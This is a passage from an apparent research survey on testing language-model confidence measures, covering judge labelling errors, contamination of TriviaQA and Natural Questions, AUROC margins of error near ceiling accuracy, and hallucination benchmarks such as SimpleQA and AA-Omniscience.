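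Ilia and Aziz have the stronger argument in principle, but how much it matters depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a judge marks 3% of right answers wrong and, as in the earlier example, $B$ is 0.8 for one measure and 0.5 for the other. At 70% accuracy, these errors would shift the comparison by about 0.02. Perplexity led semantic entropy by between 0.024 and 0.049 on TriviaQA in Cao and colleagues' tests, so it would still rank higher. At 95% accuracy, the shift would be 0.11, enough to reverse the order.

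A hand-labelled sample of 100 answers can show that a confidence measure has fallen from first to sixth, but it is too small to confirm an AUROC difference of 0.03. For a strong model, it is better to check by hand every answer that the judge rejected. When the model is 95% accurate, this removes nearly all the distortion in the example, because the few wrong answers that the judge accepted hardly affect AUROC.

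A judge needs more scrutiny when the same model also supplies the confidence values. Santilli and colleagues warn that the judge's errors are then likely to be related to the confidence measure, which could inflate the measure's score. For example, the same mistake may lead the model to give a wrong answer high confidence and then mark it right.

In *Position*, Chen and colleagues go further and call it circular to evaluate one language model with another. They want every confidence measure to pass tests that a program can mark, such as running code or checking the answer to a mathematics problem, before anyone applies it to open-ended text. That charge is too strong for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where the judge has a reference answer and people can check its labels. Success on code would also be weak evidence of success on quiz questions. *Addressing Pitfalls* included tests on code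 and on text with fixed constraints, and different measures did well on different tasks.

Liu and colleagues avoid the labelling step by using multiple-choice questions. They remove the list of options from the prompt and insert each option as if it were the model's own free-form answer. One question asks in what terms people generally describe climate. The method calculates a confidence for "sand" and another for "local weather conditions", and the dataset already records which is right.

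This removes labelling errors, except any in the dataset's own answer key. But the question-writer invented the wrong options, and a model might never produce "sand" by itself. A measure that gives "sand" low confidence may still fail to detect the plausible mistakes that the model does make. Liu and colleagues present the method as an addition to tests on generated answers, not a replacement.

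## Training-data overlap and near-ceiling scores

TriviaQA and Natural Questions have been on the web since 2017 and 2019, so a language model's training data may include test questions together with their answers. The strongest models also answer so many of the questions correctly that few errors remain for a confidence measure to detect.

### Test questions that repeat training questions

Some of the overlap is between a dataset's own training and test questions. The datasets' creators split the questions at random. No question occurs twice in the same words, but quiz-setters and search users often word questions about the same fact differently, so a test question can ask for the same fact as a training question. Lewis and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the test questions of NQ-Open and the 11,313 unfiltered TriviaQA questions.

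In an automated comparison, 71.7% of TriviaQA's test questions and 63.6% of NQ-Open's shared at least one reference answer with a training question. TriviaQA's longer lists of accepted answers give it more chances to match.

Programs are less reliable at recognising paraphrases, so three annotators looked for repeated questions by hand. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, they read up to 50 training questions with a similar answer. They found a duplicate for 33.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 32.5% of the NQ-Open questions. For example, one TriviaQA test question asks who Isaac's eldest son was in the Bible, and a training question asks for Isaac's first born. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words.

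Lewis and colleagues then compared exact-match accuracy on three groups of questions. The last row of the table shows the accuracy of a program that copies the answer to the most similar training question.

| System (2020) | Dataset | All questions | Repeated question | New question, answer seen in training | New question, new answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, with Wikipedia passages | NQ-Open | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
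| | TriviaQA | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 42.8% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, closed-book | NQ-Open | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART, closed-book | NQ-Open | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| | TriviaQA | 26.7% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 0.8% |
| Copying the nearest training answer | NQ-Open | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| | TriviaQA | 28.9% | 81.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |

BART did slightly worse than the copying program on both datasets, and it almost never produced a correct answer that was missing from the training set. Memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Common answers such as countries are rarer in the last group, so its questions are probably harder.

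These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because all of these systems learned from the datasets' training questions, while most current language models answer without such training. The duplicates still matter when researchers train a confidence measure. A probe trained on TriviaQA's training questions will be tested on some of the same questions, and it may recognise them instead of detecting whether the model knows the answer.

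### How researchers look for memorised questions

Test questions can also appear in the web pages used to train language models. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists four kinds of exposure: the exact test item, a paraphrase of it, the document behind the question, and a later discussion of the dataset. Exposure to the document is not a flaw in a closed-book test, since a model can recall only facts that were in its training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a newer closed-book test that requires Wikipedia to support every answer, so that the facts are probably in the models' training data.

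The usual way to find test items is to search the training text for runs of words from the questions. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) did this for four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models, using matches of at least eight tokens. It then estimated how much the matches had raised each model's score:

$$\text{gain}=\text{accuracy}(\text{all questions})-\text{accuracy}(\text{questions without a match}).$$

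If a model gets 70% of all questions right but only 66% of those without a match in its training data, the gain from overlap is 4 points. On TriviaQA, this gain was statistically significant for all seven models under two of the four matching methods, while on Natural Questions it was significant for at most two models under any method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) likewise found virtually no effect on the Natural Questions score, although it flagged 52% of the dataset as overlapping with the training data.

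A gain does not prove that the model memorised the test item, because a model is more likely to know the answers to questions about famous facts, and these questions are also more likely to have a match on the web. The larger Llama 1 models gained less on TriviaQA than the smaller ones, probably because they already did well on the questions without a match.

Matches between benchmark questions and training text vary in what they contain. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) used a language model to sort the matches for a range of benchmarks by whether the web page gave the answer along with the question. A large majority of the pages contained both word for word, but some gave the answer only in ordinary prose, and others gave no answer. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) flagged a training text that explains the word "vitreous" because it shared a run of words with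 a question in a spoken version of TriviaQA. Such a text could teach a model the fact without including the quiz question.

Some developers now remove documents that match benchmark data before they train a model. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, searched part of their training data for every split of the benchmarks they use. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that a processing error made the first version of their tool fail on SQuAD 2.0. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes another family of open models, reports few matches, but its developers removed documents only for the 18 benchmarks whose results they published, and their search cannot find paraphrased or translated questions.

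Outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models, but they can test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's questions in their published order than in a shuffled order. This test detects training on the whole file but not training on the questions separately. Researchers can also look for unusually high probabilities on individual questions, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that this signal can be weak in modern models. The share of TriviaQA or Natural Questions that current commercial models have memorised is therefore unknown.

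### Whether memorisation invalidates a confidence test

One cautious approach is to leave out every answer that a model may have memorised. For questions based on public life-expectancy tables, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) measured calibration only on the 4,188 responses that showed no evidence of memorisation.

In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to predict chemical properties and state their uncertainty. They argue that a test of uncertainty needs values the models cannot recall, because a recalled value has almost no error and requires no judgement about a prediction. To detect recall, they named the dataset and asked each model for the published value to three significant figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the values in a well-known set of solubility measurements.

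The models stated less uncertainty about molecules whose values they recalled, as they should. Their stated uncertainty also predicted the size of their errors better on this solubility dataset than on three datasets they had not memorised, with rank correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 instead of mostly 0.2 to 0.4. However, TabPFN, a statistical model trained only on synthetic data, also reached 0.4 to 0.6 on the solubility data, so the higher correlation may come partly from the dataset itself.

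The argument is weaker for closed-book quiz questions, because they test recall. If a model names Portugal as the home of fado, high confidence is appropriate whether it learned this from an encyclopedia or from a copy of TriviaQA. Memorisation mainly makes these questions easier and less representative of new ones.

It can still inflate AUROC. Suppose a measure has an AUROC of 0.75 on questions the model has not memorised. If 30% of the model's right answers come from memorised items, and all of these have higher confidence than every wrong answer, the overall score is

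$$0.3\times1+0.7\times0.75=0.825.$$

The measure is no better at detecting errors on new questions, so a user who relied on the higher figure would overestimate it. Memorisation is a bigger problem when the reference answer is wrong. A model that has memorised "Pentecost" as TriviaQA's answer to the Ascension Day question would give that wrong answer confidently, and the test would mark it correct.

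CoQA gives the model the passage, so having seen it in training may matter less. But if the model has also memorised the answers, the test no longer shows whether its confidence reflects how well it read the passage.

### How accurate strong models are

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes TriviaQA and Natural Questions as saturated, meaning that modern models score too high on them for the results to distinguish the best models. The paper gives no accuracy figures for either dataset.

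Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved a near-ceiling accuracy of 95.6%, according to human labels, on Estienne and colleagues' (2026) curated subset of TriviaQA. Its accuracy on the full dataset could be lower because some of the questions there are faulty.

Accuracy on NQ-Open is harder to establish. In 2023, Wang and colleagues removed questions whose answers change over time, and people judged 78.8% of GPT-4's answers to the remaining questions correct. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered about 95% of the single-answer questions correctly, but these were newly written from Natural Questions material, so the result does not apply to NQ-Open as a whole. It does suggest that much of NQ-Open's apparent difficulty comes from ambiguous and outdated questions.

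In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often abandon a benchmark once scores level off at 90–95% and blame the remaining errors on bad labels. They warn against dismissing these errors. They re-examined samples from 15 such benchmarks, though not TriviaQA or Natural Questions, by reading every question that at least one strong model had got wrong.

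Vendrow and colleagues removed 193 of the 750 questions they had sampled from three reading datasets because the questions were faulty. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, every model they tested still made genuine mistakes. The last 5% of errors can therefore help test reliability if people check the labels and enough errors remain.

### How wide the margin of error becomes

A model with 95% accuracy makes only 50 errors on 1,000 questions. AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so 950 right answers cannot make up for having so few wrong ones. A standard approximation, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, gives the standard error. With $A$ for the AUROC and $n_+$ and $n_-$ for the numbers of right and wrong answers,

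$$\mathrm{SE}(A)=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}},$$

$$Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

$Q_1$ estimates the probability that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one, and $Q_2$ the probability that one random right answer has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. For an AUROC of 0.80 and 950 right answers, $Q_1$ is 0.667, $Q_2$ is 0.711 and the standard error is 0.025. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.05, so the interval runs from 0.75 to 0.85.

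| Accuracy on 1,000 questions | Wrong answers | 95% margin on an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | ±0.027 |
| 80% | 200 | ±0.029 |
| 90% | 100 | ±0.036 |
| 95% | 50 | ±0.048 |
| 99% | 10 | ±0.103 |

The approximation assumes a particular shape for the two confidence distributions. If both are normal with equal spread, the margin at 95% accuracy is about 0.06. Neither figure accounts for wrong labels, which also matter more as accuracy rises.

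A margin of error of 0.05 is larger than many of the gaps between confidence measures, including perplexity's lead over semantic entropy in Cao and colleagues' TriviaQA tests. Comparing two measures on the same answers reduces the margin on the difference between them, because the same difficult questions affect both scores. If their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference equals the margin on each score. A test on which the model gets 95% of the answers right needs about three times as many questions to be as precise as one on which it gets half right.

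### Results for GPT-5.2

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues tested seven models on 1,500 test questions from TriviaQA and 500 from Natural Questions for their systematic review, *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025, last revised July 2026). For GPT-5.2, they compared semantic entropy, based on ten sampled answers, with the confidence the model stated on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

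| GPT-5.2 | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: calibration error | Natural Questions: AUROC | Natural Questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.624 | 0.328 | 0.603 | 0.263 |
| Stated confidence | 0.595 | 0.201 | 0.648 | 0.342 |

Neither semantic entropy nor stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC on TriviaQA and stated confidence had the higher AUROC on Natural Questions, but neither difference is reliable. If about half of the answers counted as right, the margin of error on each score is roughly 0.03 for TriviaQA and 0.05 for Natural Questions, about as large as the differences between the two measures.

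The labels are a more serious problem. Abbasli and colleagues labelled an answer correct only if it scored above 0.3 on BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. GPT-5.2's answers to Natural Questions had an average BLEU score of 0.120. Since BLEU cannot be negative, at most 0.120/0.3, or 40%, of the answers could have scored above the cutoff. If GPT-5.2 answered as accurately as GPT-4 did in 2023, at least about half of its correct answers were labelled wrong.

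The wording of the answers also had a large effect on TriviaQA scores. When GPT-5.2 was prompted to reason step by step, its average BLEU score fell from 0.458 to 0.031, so at most about 10% of the answers can have passed. Abbasli and colleagues acknowledge that BLEU is sensitive to length and say they also checked exact match, but differently worded answers fail exact match too.

They also converted semantic entropy $H$ into a confidence value of $1-H/\log M$, where $M$ is the number of different meanings among the ten answers. This gives zero confidence both to a model that splits its ten answers evenly between two meanings and to one that gives ten answers with different meanings, although the second is far less certain. Much of the poor result may therefore come from the labels and this conversion, so the result is weak evidence that semantic entropy fails on strong models.

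### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 because models were scoring too high on the older datasets. Its 4,326 questions mostly ask for obscure facts with one short answer, and each has at least two supporting web pages, chosen by different people. A judge marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, so declining no longer counts as an error.

Haas and colleagues found wrong answers and a lot of repetition in SimpleQA. For example, 119 questions are about when Colombian municipalities were founded. To make SimpleQA Verified, they removed repeated sources and similar questions, balanced the topics, checked conflicting sources and kept 1,000 questions. They also set acceptable ranges for many numerical answers. A response that lists several guesses without choosing one counts as not attempted rather than correct.

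At several stages, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This makes the test harder but can also concentrate faulty questions. For example, if 2% of reference answers are wrong, and models miss all of those questions but only half of the others, nearly 4% of the missed questions have a wrong reference answer. Checking the sources reduces this risk, but Haas and colleagues selected for difficulty once more after the check.

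The main score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect answers and $n$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{n+c+i}.$$

Guessing raises this score whenever the model's chance of being right exceeds $F/2$. At a score of 55.6%, a guess with a 30% chance of being right is therefore worth making. The table shows results from September 2025, with an added column for the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

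| Model | Attempted | Right, of all questions | Right, of attempted questions | F | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 55.9% | 55.6% | +11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 53.8% | 52.3% | +7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 39.9% | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 54.1% | 28.3% | +2.9 |

GPT-4.1 has a higher official score than Claude Opus 4, but Claude gave far fewer wrong answers. A user who prefers no answer to a wrong one might reasonably choose Claude.

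### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give wrong answers more weight. An automated system at the testing firm Artificial Analysis wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and kept those that leading models found difficult. The prompt tells each model to answer only if it is confident. With $p$ for partly correct answers and $a$ for questions the model declined, the two main scores are

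$$\text{index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

Guessing raises the expected score on this index only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and unanswered questions.

When the index launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly and had the highest index score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the index and note that no model declined nearly that often.

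Hallucination rates still differ widely between models. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, November 2026) and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). A low rate is informative only alongside accuracy, because a model can reach zero by declining to answer every question.

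A decision to answer or decline also shows only whether the model's confidence passed one threshold. To test how well a measure ranks answers, researchers need a confidence value for each answer. They can collect these values on the newer questions too, as Santilli and colleagues did with SimpleQA.

### What the older datasets still offer

Near-ceiling scores are a problem mainly for the strongest models. Small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B still make many errors on both datasets, and they are the ones whose internal activations researchers can study. Researchers can also compare a new measure with years of published results, as long as they use the same labelling rule and question set.

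A large test set partly makes up for the low error rate of an accurate model. A model with 95% accuracy would still get about 500 of TriviaQA's 9,960 questions wrong, and an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of about 0.015. With NQ-Open's 3,610 questions, the margin would be about 0.025.

Natural Questions also preserves what people typed into a search engine, including vague wording and mistaken assumptions. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience avoid ambiguity and favour facts that few people know, so they show less about how a model handles an ordinary question. The closed-book test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* is meant to combine the two approaches. Its questions reflect the interests of many users, but it includes only difficult ones that have a stable answer or specify a date.
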